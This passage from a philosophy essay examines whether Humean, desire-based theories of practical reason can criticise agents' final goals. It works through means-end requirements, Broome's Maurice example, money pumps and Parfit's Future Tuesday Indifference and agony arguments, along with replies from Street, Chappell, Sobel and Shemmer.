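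This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but it makes "rationally advisable" a weaker term than many people expect, because it describes only how an action relates to a person's values. Hubin accepts this. He says he would urge people with Nazi values to act *against* the reasons they have in his sense. He has no argument to offer someone who isn't interested in which actions serve an agent's values.

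One can still ask why wanting something should be the brute fact that matters. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person disposed to turn on any radio she sees is off, and couldn't see how this gave her even a weak reason to do so. Hubin agrees, but says that a disposition isn't enough for valuing something, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing that. He suspects that adding to the story wouldn't have satisfied Quinn either. Suppose the person also feels pleased when a radio comes on and regrets the ones she misses. Some people will say that she now has a reason to turn them on, and others that she only has a more elaborate compulsion. Hubin's definition gives a clear answer if she values having the radios on, but it can't show that he has captured what people are asking when they ask what they have reason to do.

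Korsgaard's argument therefore works best against Humeans who make a stronger claim than Hubin's. The goal of counting needs no defence if the friend means only that a tally counter would help with it, but if the friend means that the man would be making some further mistake by not buying one, we can fairly ask why the counting matters.

### Taking the means or dropping the end

Another possible reply to Korsgaard changes what the requirement says. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. It would be absurd to conclude that he ought to intend the murder, as though he could create a duty to kill just by wanting to keep his position. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. It arises if we read the requirement like this:

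On the narrow-scope view, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you ought to intend that means.

Many philosophers, including Broome, have preferred a version in which "ought" applies to the whole combination:

On the wide-scope view, you ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe that achieving it requires intending a certain means, you intend that means.

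If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he must murder his rival to do so, he can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by intending the murder, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief. He violates it if he keeps both the intention and the belief but does not intend the murder.

The wide-scope requirement gives a Humean a good answer to the simple idea behind Korsgaard's argument, which is that a means can't inherit a claim on us from an end that has none. The Humean can accept this, because the requirement doesn't imply that the means has any claim on us. It is more like the requirement not to believe both that the shop is open and that it is shut, which we can accept without thinking there is good evidence for either belief.

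However, the friend then can't give the advice he wanted to, that the grass counter ought to buy a tally counter. He can say only that the man ought either to buy one or to change his mind about something. To recommend the purchase, the friend also has to say that the counting is worth continuing, or at least that the man will continue it.

The wide-scope requirement also faces a problem if people can't give up some of their ends. Suppose the ruler can't give up his intention or his belief. Then he can satisfy the requirement only by intending the murder. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, it again seems to follow that he ought to intend it. Defenders of the wide-scope version must either reject that principle or deny that someone who can't change his intention or belief ought to satisfy the requirement.

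Humeans also need to say why anyone should be coherent. The encyclopedia entry describes several attempts. Jonathan Way points to the mental effort people waste when they keep an intention, and monitor their progress towards it, without intending the means. Michael Bratman argues that a person who is incoherent in this way fails to govern himself, and that we have a reason to govern ourselves for its own sake. If Bratman is right, self-government is worth having whether or not a person wants it, which is the sort of claim Humeans hoped to avoid. They could say instead that nearly everyone wants to govern their own life, but then the reason wouldn't apply to someone who doesn't.

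Joseph Raz takes the more modest view that incoherence is a sign that a person's rational capacities aren't working well, just as blurred vision is a sign that his eyes aren't. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to make those capacities work well on every occasion. Suppose a woman knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. Her intentions now fit together better, and she does seem to have met some standard, but it is hard to believe that this gave her any reason to intend the poisoning. Raz's view makes sense of this case, and a Humean can accept it without a standard for ends. But it has the same limitation as Hubin's, because it doesn't imply that anyone ought to take the means.

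### The parity argument

Humeans who do think that everyone ought to take the means to their ends face another objection, which Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, finds in the work of Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard. The requirement is supposed to apply to people whatever they want, even if they have no desire to take the means to their ends. So it can't be explained by saying that everybody has that desire, perhaps because of how human beings evolved. Anyone who accepts the requirement therefore accepts at least one requirement of reason that doesn't depend on desire, and can't reject requirements of prudence or morality merely because they wouldn't depend on desire either.

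The argument removes one objection to objective standards for goals, but it doesn't show that any such standards exist. Similarly, if you believe in prime numbers, you can't dismiss ghosts on the ground that everything real is physical, but you may have other reasons to dismiss them. A Humean might still reject objective standards for goals because people agree much less about which ends are worth having than about the need to take the means to their ends.

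A Humean might also argue that means-end reasoning has a special role. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the other premises are true then the conclusion must be true, and the tortoise still won't draw it. Adding premises doesn't help, because he isn't willing to reason from them. In the same way, if a woman wants to keep her job and knows what she must do to keep it, but has no tendency to take means to her ends, we can't help by giving her the further goal of being rational, because she wouldn't take the means to that goal either.

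According to the encyclopedia entry, James Dreier concludes from this that instrumental rationality has a special status. A Humean could add that a person can act on his goals without caring about morality, but can hardly act on any goal if he never takes means to his ends. This difference is principled, so a Humean can accept a means-end requirement without being committed to moral ones. But it may show only that means-end reasoning is a capacity every agent needs. Ralph Wedgwood points out that a person who has a capacity can still ask why he should exercise it.

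Finlay answers the parity argument by denying that there is any means-end requirement. He thinks that a genuine requirement of reason would have to pass two tests. It must be possible to break it, and it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He then considers a series of versions:

- **"Take the means to whatever you desire."** This is unreasonable because the means may be beyond a person's powers, or he may not know about them, or there may be several and he needs only one.
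- **"Try to take the means that you believe are necessary and within your power."** Suppose that a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. The sensible thing is to give up the plan, which this version doesn't allow.
- **"Try to take those means or stop desiring the end."** Suppose that someone values world peace and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He won't do that, but it is unreasonable to say that he must therefore stop valuing peace.

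The last case suggests that the requirement should apply only to ends a person wills, not to everything he desires. But if willing an end means trying to achieve it, it is hard to see how a person could will an end without even trying to take the means he thinks necessary. *Against All Reason?* concludes that some versions of the requirement are reasonable and others are possible to violate, but that no version is both.

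This conclusion depends on what we say about people like the depressed man who doesn't answer the letter on which his job depends. If he still intends to keep the job, he seems to break a reasonable requirement. Finlay would have to say that he no longer wills the end and merely wishes for it. That may be true of some people in his position, but it is hard to believe of all of them. Finlay himself notes that someone can decide tonight to drive to work tomorrow and then fail to make the effort in the morning. So it seems that someone can be committed to an end in a way that is stronger than desiring it but weaker than actually trying to achieve it.

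Clear cases may be less common than they seem. The encyclopedia entry describes a student who intends to earn a doctorate but doesn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork. She isn't incoherent if she trusts herself to form that intention when the time comes. A person is incoherent only if he believes he must form the intention now, as the man with the letter does. But one clear case would show that people can break the requirement.

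If Finlay is right, Humeans can keep their view that all normativity comes from desire, but they can't say that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. This is close to Hume's own position, as Millgram and Hampton read him. *Practical Nihilism* argues that this possibility leaves Korsgaard's argument incomplete. Her argument may show that people can't accept only a means-end requirement, but they could respond by giving up that requirement, which Korsgaard assumes isn't a real option.

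### Maurice's holiday

Most Humeans who work with theories of rational choice accept consistency requirements as well as the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. This looks like a purely formal rule that anyone could accept without judging the value of A, B or C.

In *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that the rule must be supplemented with judgments of value. A moderate Humean, in his sense, thinks that a person's preferences can conflict with one another but no single preference is irrational. An extreme Humean thinks that reason doesn't limit preferences at all. In Broome's example, Maurice is choosing between visiting Rome, going mountaineering and staying at home. Mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at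 home when he could have gone mountaineering.

| Choice offered | What Maurice prefers | His reason | Preference if "home" is one outcome | Preference if "home" is two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him | Rome > mountaineering | Rome > mountaineering |
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him | Home > Rome | Home, having turned down Rome > Rome |
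| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly | Mountaineering > home | Mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering |

If staying at home is a single outcome, Maurice's preferences run in a circle: he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. This violates transitivity. But Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down a boring trip is not the same as staying at home after turning down a frightening one. If we count these as different outcomes, his preferences form a single line from best to worst:

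1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular, though he hasn't changed any of his choices. His explanation is also fairly sensible, since many people care whether they have been cowardly.

But anyone can defend circular choices by redescribing the options. Suppose a woman picks an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. She can say that an apple chosen over an orange is a different outcome from an apple refused for a pear. If we describe every fruit by what else was on offer, the three choices involve six different outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. A circle needs the same outcome to appear in more than one choice, so there is no circle. This works for any number of options and any pattern of choices between pairs, so transitivity rules out none of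 these patterns.

The rule can forbid something only if we say that some differences don't count. Suppose it is irrational to care what one turned down in order to stay at home. Then Maurice must be indifferent between the top and bottom outcomes on his list, but he ranks them three steps apart, so he is inconsistent after all. But this assumes that a certain difference isn't worth caring about. A Humean is not supposed to treat such judgments as requirements of reason, because what people care about for its own sake is part of their final goals. So it seems that a moderate Humean must either accept some standard for what is worth caring about or accept that consistency doesn't limit anyone's choices.

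### The money pump

Defenders of transitivity often say that people with circular preferences could lose money without limit. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome, and a dealer makes him three offers:

1. He can pay $1 to swap Rome for a week at home. He prefers home to Rome, so he pays.
2. He can pay $1 to swap the week at home for mountaineering. He prefers mountaineering to home, so he pays.
3. He can pay $1 to swap mountaineering for Rome. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he pays.

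Maurice again has a ticket to Rome, and he is $3 poorer. If the dealer repeats the offers a hundred times, Maurice will lose $300. This argument seems to suit a Humean, because it relies only on the fact that Maurice has lost money he wanted to keep and got nothing for it, not on any claim that he is wrong to want any of the holidays.

But the example doesn't answer Broome. If Maurice considers each offer on its own, he will pay the same $3 even if his preferences are transitive. First he pays to stay at home, when the only trip he has turned down is Rome. When the dealer then offers him mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning that down, so he pays to go mountaineering to avoid being a coward. Then he pays to go to Rome instead because mountaineering frightens him.

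If Maurice foresaw all three offers, he could avoid the trap. If his preferences are transitive, he would realise that he could never end up at home having turned down only Rome, and he would keep his original ticket. If they are cyclic, he would pay $1 to stay at home and refuse the second offer, knowing that accepting it led back to Rome. His losses depend partly on how far ahead he looks, not just on whether his preferences are transitive.

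Someone who pays to trade three objects in a circle may still have got something for his money. Hubin describes a spa where each room costs a dollar to enter. Arnold pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and finally the jacuzzi again. He is back where he started and has spent another $3, but nobody thinks he is irrational, since he enjoyed each room. The trader could likewise want to own each object for a short time. Hubin argues that behaviour alone can't distinguish such a person from someone with circular preferences. We call the trades a waste because we assume that nobody would want to own a thing for a few minutes, which is an assumption about what people care about.

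The money pump could still be useful as a practical warning. Someone who cares about money and often meets dealers like this one has a reason to change his preferences or to think further ahead. But that is ordinary means-end advice, so it doesn't show that circular preferences are irrational in themselves.

### Letting the agent decide which differences matter

A Humean can reply that nobody needs to judge which differences are worth caring about, because the agent's own attitudes settle which ones count. In his earlier paper, Hubin describes a man who badly wants the respect of his estranged brother. A surgeon offers to produce that respect by operating on the brother's brain. The man would answer that he doesn't want it that way. To him, earned respect and surgically produced respect are different outcomes. Hubin says that a description of an outcome should include everything that affects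 how much the agent values it for its own sake, and he allows this to include which alternatives were available. So splitting Maurice's week at home into two outcomes is not suspicious if Maurice does care about cowardice.

Martin makes the same three choices as Maurice but doesn't care what he turned down, so a week at home is the same to him whatever the alternative was. His preferences do run in a circle, so transitivity does rule something out: making those choices while being indifferent to the difference that would make sense of them. The Humean can say this without claiming that Martin *ought* to be indifferent.

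This reply saves transitivity, but the rule now restricts very little. Anyone can avoid breaking it by caring about the right difference between the options, however odd, and the Humean can't say that it's wrong to care about it. If Martin came to dislike having turned down any trip whose name begins with M, his circle of preferences would disappear just as Maurice's did. A moderate Humean can accept this, but he can't tell from people's choices alone who is inconsistent, because Maurice and Martin choose alike.

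## Goals that seem irrational whatever the agent wants

A Humean can't call someone unreasonable for caring a great deal about whether the name of a trip begins with M. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some differences aren't worth caring about, and that a person who cares about them can be irrational even if he knows all the facts and his preferences fit together. Most of his examples involve pain. People agree about these more easily than about someone who counts blades of grass, because to criticise a person who chooses agony they need only think that agony is bad for whoever suffers it, and don't need a view about what makes a life worthwhile.

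### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares greatly about his future pleasures and pains. He cares about them equally whenever they will occur, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. On each Tuesday, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. Parfit called this Future Tuesday Indifference.

Suppose that on Sunday the man must choose between a painful operation on Tuesday and a much less painful one on Wednesday. He will choose the Tuesday operation. He would accept agony on any future Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on some other day.

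Parfit ruled out the mistakes that might explain this choice. The man doesn't care about future Tuesdays, even though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, and he has no other belief that would help to justify his indifference.

Parfit's argument that the man is irrational goes roughly as follows:

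1. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. The fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
5. So his preference is irrational.

Parfit used "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He allowed that a person can sensibly prefer the worse of two pains, for example as a penance or to toughen himself up. He also thought nobody is irrational just for liking or disliking a sensation. Some people love cold showers, and some hate the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks that sound much the same. Thomas Nagel gave the example of a person who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit accepted even this desire, calling it an excellent whim.

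To answer the objection that the Tuesday man is too bizarre to judge, Parfit described a second man who is closer to ordinary people. Many of us care more about the near future than the distant future, and our concern fades gradually. Parfit's second man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. The only reason he can give is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Parfit thought it might be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off, but found it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 rather than week 52.

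Another of Parfit's characters, the Within-a-Mile Altruist, gives generously to the victims of a fire if they live less than a mile from his home, but won't help people who live a mile and a quarter away. He cares much less about anyone more than a mile away, and isn't just trying to limit his spending. Parfit thought that a man who cared about nobody but himself would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational, whereas this man is irrational, even though he does more good.

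These comparisons make it harder to dismiss the Tuesday man as a freak, but they also raise the question of which ways of caring about time are acceptable, and why. Podgorski (2025) notes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that common sense counts some as rational and others not, and that these verdicts are surprisingly hard to justify.

### Drawing an arbitrary line and being inconsistent

The Tuesday man draws an arbitrary line, but his preferences can still be consistent. Suppose he scores each possible future by adding up the pain in it, leaving out all future Tuesdays, and prefers the future with the lowest score. An operation with 90 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and one with 5 units on Wednesday scores 5, so he picks Tuesday. Because he ranks every option by a single number, his preferences can't run in a circle, and they are as consistent as those of someone who counts all seven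 days.

His preferences do change over time. On Monday he would pay a dollar to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it will hurt more then. On Tuesday morning he cares about that day's pain again, so he would pay another dollar to move it back. He ends up with the original operation and two dollars less. But many people want different things at different times without being incoherent at any one time. And the loss of two dollars doesn't explain why choosing agony seems wrong.

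Still, some philosophers have tried to treat the arbitrary line as a kind of incoherence. In *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a blog post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls the Tuesday man's preference ad hoc and says the man's desires would be more coherent if he treated Tuesdays like other days. In *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), Chappell associates this line of thought mainly with Michael Smith. If it works, a Humean can criticise the Tuesday man using only the demand for coherence.

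Parfit denied that Humeans could call the man's exception for Tuesdays arbitrary. To do so, they would have to say that a pain's being on a Tuesday doesn't give him a reason to care less about it. Most of us prefer the milder of two pains, and to explain why *this* distinction isn't arbitrary, Humeans would have to say that a pain's being milder does give us a reason to care less about it. Both are claims about what is worth caring about. Broome made much the same point about Maurice, whose preferences are intransitive only if some differences between outcomes aren't worth caring about.

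An anonymous sceptic in the comments on *Examples of Irrational Desires* shows where valuing uniformity for its own sake leads. If the Tuesday man would be more coherent without his exception, then an egoist would be more coherent if he also cared about other people's happiness, and more coherent still if he cared about every organism and every emotion. The most uniform preferences would belong to someone who didn't prefer any outcome to any other. Chappell replied that it isn't objectionably arbitrary to prefer happiness to misery, and that whether a preference is arbitrary in this way depends on which distinctions have real normative significance. The reply is sensible, but it concedes Parfit's point, because the criticism of the Tuesday man now relies on a judgment about value.

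### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. She thinks that all of a person's reasons come from that person's own evaluative attitudes, and she accepts that even a coherent Caligula could have reason to torture people. She argued that once we fill in the Tuesday man's psychology, he seems strange but not clearly irrational. Chappell describes her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

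Street distinguishes two interpretations of the man. On one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he wakes up horrified and tries to cancel it. This interpretation is closest to Parfit's wording. But the man's preferences then conflict from one day to the next, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. If we feel that something is wrong, it may be because the man on Monday is treating the man on Tuesday badly, as though he were someone else.

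On the other interpretation, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy and supposes that he goes through a psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He feels the sensation but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems reasonable for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

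Chappell objects that Indy isn't really choosing suffering. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So his experiences differ on Tuesdays, and he may care about that difference rather than the day of the week. Chappell says that to test Parfit's claim, we need a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts pain because he thinks of it as being on a Tuesday. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would feel as terrible to him as it ever does.

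Chappell then has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. If necessary, the machine will make him believe that Tuesday is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and his scheduling was reasonable only because he normally doesn't suffer on them. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

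This shows that Indy is a poor test of Parfit's claim, but not that the third man is irrational. Street could say that a man who chooses intense suffering on Tuesday is even stranger than Indy, without calling him irrational. Chappell would answer that the man seems as irrational as ever, but that is the intuition Street was questioning. One reader who accepted Chappell's objection to Indy still noticed that he was filling in details the story leaves open.

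### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gave a simpler argument that doesn't mention the calendar. Imagine someone who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. He has thought about it carefully, with all the relevant facts, and he still has no desire to avoid it. T. R. Edward sets out Parfit's premises, from which the conclusion follows directly:

1. This person has a reason to avoid the future agony.
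2. If a desire-based theory is true, he has no such reason.
3. So desire-based theories are false.

The second premise applies to theories that appeal only to a person's present motives. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit distinguishes two forms of these theories. In the first, you have a reason to do something if it might help fulfil one of your present desires. In the second, you have a reason to do something if you would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. The person who faces agony has no present desire to avoid it and wouldn't acquire one by deliberating, so neither form gives him a reason to avoid it unless avoiding it serves some other aim of his.

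Parfit thought that someone could be like this, even though a sensation isn't agony unless the person who has it badly wants it to stop. In his view, the person must want this only while the agony lasts. He thought that a pain is bad because we dislike the sensation, and that we can't dislike a sensation we aren't yet having. Wanting to avoid it in advance is a separate attitude, which a person could lack on Monday even if he will be in agony on Friday.

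Sobel (2011) points out in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that the first premise has an advantage over an older objection to desire-based theories, which is that everyone has reason to be moral. Many desire-based theorists are willing to say that some people have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that some have no reason to avoid being in agony next week.

### Desires that seem to give no reason

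The agony argument is about a reason that desire-based theories leave out. The reading notes *Parfit, Derek* (2012) describe another of Parfit's cases, in which a fully informed person *wants* to be in agony in the future. Desire-based theories seem to wrongly imply that this person has a reason to bring the agony about.

Chappell thinks objections of this second sort are more persuasive. He notes in *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) that the agony argument is also an argument against nihilists, who think nobody has reasons to do anything. He instead imagines Bob wondering whether to torture a puppy. If that is what Bob most wants, a desire-based theory implies that he has reason to do it, which even a nihilist can deny.

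Quinn gives a harmless example of the same kind, a woman who turns on every radio she finds turned off. She doesn't do it to hear music or the news, or to break the silence, and she sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn concluded that when a desire can support an action, it can do so because the person sees something good in what she wants.

Parfit went further, arguing that seeing a goal as good doesn't make it reasonable if it isn't good. In *Reasons and Persons* he pointed out that your reason for reading a book is usually something about the book, such as its wit, rather than your desire to read it. Quinn's woman can't name any such feature of radios to explain why she turns them on.

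Hubin's distinction between having a disposition and valuing something explains why a mere disposition to turn on radios gives no reason to do so. But it doesn't rule out reasons for Bob or for the person who wants future agony, if they value these things for their own sake. A Humean has to accept that they have reasons in the same sense that Hubin says people with Nazi values do.

### How desire-based theorists reply to the agony argument

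Some desire-based theorists reject the first premise. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, includes Street among those who think that something can give people a reason only if they desire it now or it is a means to what they want. On this view, future agony gives people a reason to avoid it only if they care about it now. Nearly everyone does care, so the theory gives the expected answer for nearly everyone. But its defenders must accept that the person in Parfit's example has no reason to step to the left, even if that is all it would take to avoid the agony.

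Others accept that he has a reason and try to explain it within the desire-based view. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that Parfit's criticisms of desire-based theories are mistaken. As Sobel describes Smith's proposal, a person who deliberated ideally would make his desires coherent and unified, and so would want to avoid all future agony. This proposal faces Parfit's objection that nobody can explain which distinctions are arbitrary without saying what is worth caring about.

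Sobel's own reply is more promising. He argues that a desire-based theorist can count disliking a sensation as a source of reasons. Parfit listed several differences between likings and desires, for example that we can desire future things but can like only what we are experiencing now. Sobel answers that Parfit compared likings only with desires to be or not to be in certain conscious states, and that likings might be desires of another kind. Even if they are not, a theory on which people's reasons all come from what they happen to favour and disfavour seems desire-based in spirit.

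This gives a person a reason to escape agony once it has started. To explain why he also has a reason to avoid it beforehand, Sobel adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help yourself get it. For example, if you will have a reason on Friday to be out of pain, you have a reason on Monday to cancel whatever will cause it.

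Sobel argues that a desire-based theorist can accept this principle because it doesn't require anyone to care about any particular thing in the first place. It only requires a person to take account in advance of what he will come to like or dislike, and he needs no reason for those likes and dislikes. The principle does restrict what he may end up wanting, but so does transitivity, which most desire-based theorists already accept. If Parfit insists that a theory with this principle isn't subjective, Sobel is willing to give up the label and keep the theory.

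This principle would also apply to Parfit's Tuesday man. When Tuesday comes he will hate the operation, so he has a reason on Sunday to choose the milder one on Wednesday. We could therefore criticise him without saying that agony is bad whatever anyone feels about it. The same seems true of Chappell's version, at least if the man dislikes the machine's effects as intensely on Tuesday as on any other day.

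Shemmer raises two problems for the principle:

- **It needs a justification that Sobel hasn't given.** Sobel says that by following it, a person will serve his own concerns. But this assumes that his concerns next year already count today, which is what the argument is about. Sobel also says that a person is the same person over time. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years' time will be *his* birthday too, and that it doesn't follow that he should celebrate it today.
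- **It seems to require too much.** Suppose that a scholar will lose all her intellectual interests and devote herself to making money. She has nothing against such a life, but it doesn't appeal to her now. The principle tells her to start working towards her future fortune.

Sobel notes that a narrower principle, covering only future agony, would be enough to answer Parfit and would also handle the case of the scholar. But its defenders would have to explain why future agony matters now when a future love of money doesn't, which is hard to do without saying that agony is especially bad to undergo. In a talk at LSE, Eden Lin also argued that defenders of a desire-based theory can't answer the agony argument by appealing to future desires without accepting an otherwise implausible commitment.

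Shemmer prefers a compromise on which future reasons sometimes matter now. He imagines a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope and says he doesn't care that he might end up in a wheelchair. People often misjudge what they care about, so the hiker may already care more about his future than he thinks. If so, he may have reason to adopt a steady policy of being careful, which protects him from acting on such a mistake. Shemmer accepts that the future should get more weight for some people than for others. His view explains the hiker's case well, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Parfit, who could stipulate that the person facing agony isn't mistaken about what he cares about.

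### What a value-based realist has to believe

Parfit thought that agony itself gives a person a reason to avoid it. He was a value-based realist, meaning he thought there are facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anybody wants. The New York Review of Books gives some of his examples of objective truths: happiness is good, suffering is bad, and nobody could ever deserve to suffer.

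In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit explained that this view often agrees with desire-based theories about what people should do, because most of the things people want are in some way worth having. The two views differ about why people should pursue them. Suppose you want to visit a sick friend. On a desire-based theory, your reason to go is that going would fulfil your desire. On Parfit's theory, your reason is that the visit would cheer up your friend, which is also a reason to want to go. You would have this reason even if you didn't want to go. Parfit thought that reasons for wanting things were more important than reasons for acting, and that desire-based theorists couldn't explain them.

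Parfit also held that facts about reasons are a distinct kind of fact. In his view, to say that someone has a reason to avoid agony is to say that something counts in favour of avoiding it, and we can't explain this idea in other terms. It doesn't mean that the person would be motivated to avoid agony if he were informed, nor does it describe any other psychological or causal fact.

Matters of taste are awkward for this view. If you like chocolate ice cream and I like vanilla, you seem to have a reason to choose chocolate that I don't, although neither flavour is better. Parfit can say that your reason is that you will enjoy the chocolate more. Sobel (2005) argues in *Pain for Objectivists* that neither Parfit nor T. M. Scanlon has explained such reasons as well as a desire-based theory does. Chappell, replying to comments on *Examples of Irrational Desires*, separates tastes from preferences.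 Your liking for chocolate is a brute fact about your experience and isn't open to criticism. But it gives you a reason to prefer getting the chocolate, and you would be open to criticism if you preferred the flavour you enjoy less. For the same reason, he thinks, the Tuesday man can't defend his indifference by calling it a taste.

Realists also have to explain how people could know these facts. We don't see or hear that agony is worth avoiding, and no experiment could detect it. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought we can just see that a person has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever he now wants, as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison helps somewhat, since most people think they know some arithmetic without having observed numbers. But nobody seriously denies that 1 + 1 = 2, whereas Street fully understands Parfit's example and denies what he says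 about it.

### The objection from disagreement

If careful, well-informed people can think about what is worth wanting and reach opposite conclusions, it is hard to believe that they are all recognizing facts. Parfit conceded that deep disagreement would be a problem for his view if it persisted in ideal conditions, where everyone knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. But he expected most disagreements to disappear in those conditions.

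We can also imagine beings who are fully informed, reason flawlessly and think that agony is worth pursuing. Parfit replied that merely possible disagreement would be a much weaker challenge than actual disagreement. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell objects that Parfit doesn't argue for this claim. If a view is coherent, we already know that someone could hold it, and it isn't clear what further evidence we get when somebody does. One answer is that actual disagreement may be a sign that we have made a mistake, as when two people add up the same bill and get different totals. Imagining someone who gets a different total gives us no such sign. But this answer seems to work only when both people are using a method that we have grounds to trust.

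Parfit later tried to show that actual disagreement is less deep than it looks. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he was very unsettled by his apparent disagreements with philosophers such as Bernard Williams, Street and Nietzsche, and came to interpret many of his opponents as trying to describe the same normative reality in different ways. This generous reading is hard to apply to Street, since she and Parfit gave different answers about the same man and the same operation.

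### The objection from evolution

Street is also known for an argument that starts from natural selection's large influence on what people care about. Ancestors who hated pain and loved their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not there were independent facts about value. If such facts had no effect on selection, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to the right values. We can explain our ancestors' survival by saying that people who hated injury avoided it. This explains it just as well as the claim, which a realist could make, that they survived because they could detect what was really valuable.

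The sceptic who commented on *Examples of Irrational Desires* illustrates this worry by imagining minds that evolved where making others miserable was an advantage. These minds might find it as obvious that misery is better than happiness as we find the reverse. Other minds might have evolved not to care about Tuesdays.

Parfit replied that natural selection gave humans a general ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. People can use this ability to discover truths that were useless to their ancestors, as they do in advanced mathematics. He also doubted that evolution explains the belief that we have reason to avoid agony. Our ancestors were already strongly motivated to avoid pain, so *believing* that they had a reason to avoid it would have given them little further advantage.

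That second point does not rule out an indirect evolutionary explanation. If evolution made people want to avoid agony, they may believe that everyone has reason to avoid it because they find it hard to imagine not wanting to. The belief would then be a by-product of the desire.

Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, thinks that on both evolution and disagreement Parfit conceded too much to the sceptic. He argues that a person with the right kind of psychology can know what matters, wherever that psychology came from. He also tells the sceptic that no law of physics guarantees that everyone will recognise a good reason. This position is consistent, and people take a similar one towards someone who rejects all evidence that the earth is round. But the minds who love misery could say the same about themselves. Chappell has to hold that we are right and they are wrong, although neither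 side could show this to the other.

Chappell also asks whether the sceptic thinks people *ought* to believe simpler hypotheses. If so, the sceptic already accepts one kind of "ought", and Chappell thinks accepting practical ones as well is only a small further step. The sceptic answers that he merely believes simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if Chappell is right, he has removed only a general objection to normative facts. He still has to rely on the intuition about agony to know what any of those facts are.

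### How much weight the intuitions can bear

Humeans claim that *no* final goal is contrary to reason. A single clear exception would refute them, even an imaginary one, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever been indifferent to future Tuesdays. Humeans can't refuse to consider intuitions about imaginary cases, since they rely on such intuitions when they say that the man on the windowsill is irrational.

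But an intuition about an imaginary case is good evidence only if people are responding to the case as described. It is hard to be sure of this with the Tuesday man. We may be picturing how he will feel when the surgeon starts and reacting to the cruelty of what he is doing to himself. Or we may be imagining what *we* would want in his place. Either would make his choice seem crazy whether or not there are facts about what is worth wanting. Chappell's version rules out the possibility that the man doesn't really suffer, but not these other explanations, which are about our own reactions.

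Even if we trust the intuition that everyone has reason to avoid future agony, whether or not they now want to, we still don't have a case against the grass counter. On Parfit's account, agony is bad because the person in it intensely dislikes what he is feeling, but Rawls's man enjoys counting grass. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit allowed that when fulfilling a desire would give someone pleasure, the pleasure gives him a reason to fulfil it. Parfit and Hume's modern followers would therefore agree that the man has some reason to count grass. To call his goal unreasonable, a realist would have to show that other things he could do with his life are more worth doing even though he wouldn't enjoy them, and people's intuitions about that vary much more than their intuitions about agony.

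## Standards drawn from the agent's own point of view

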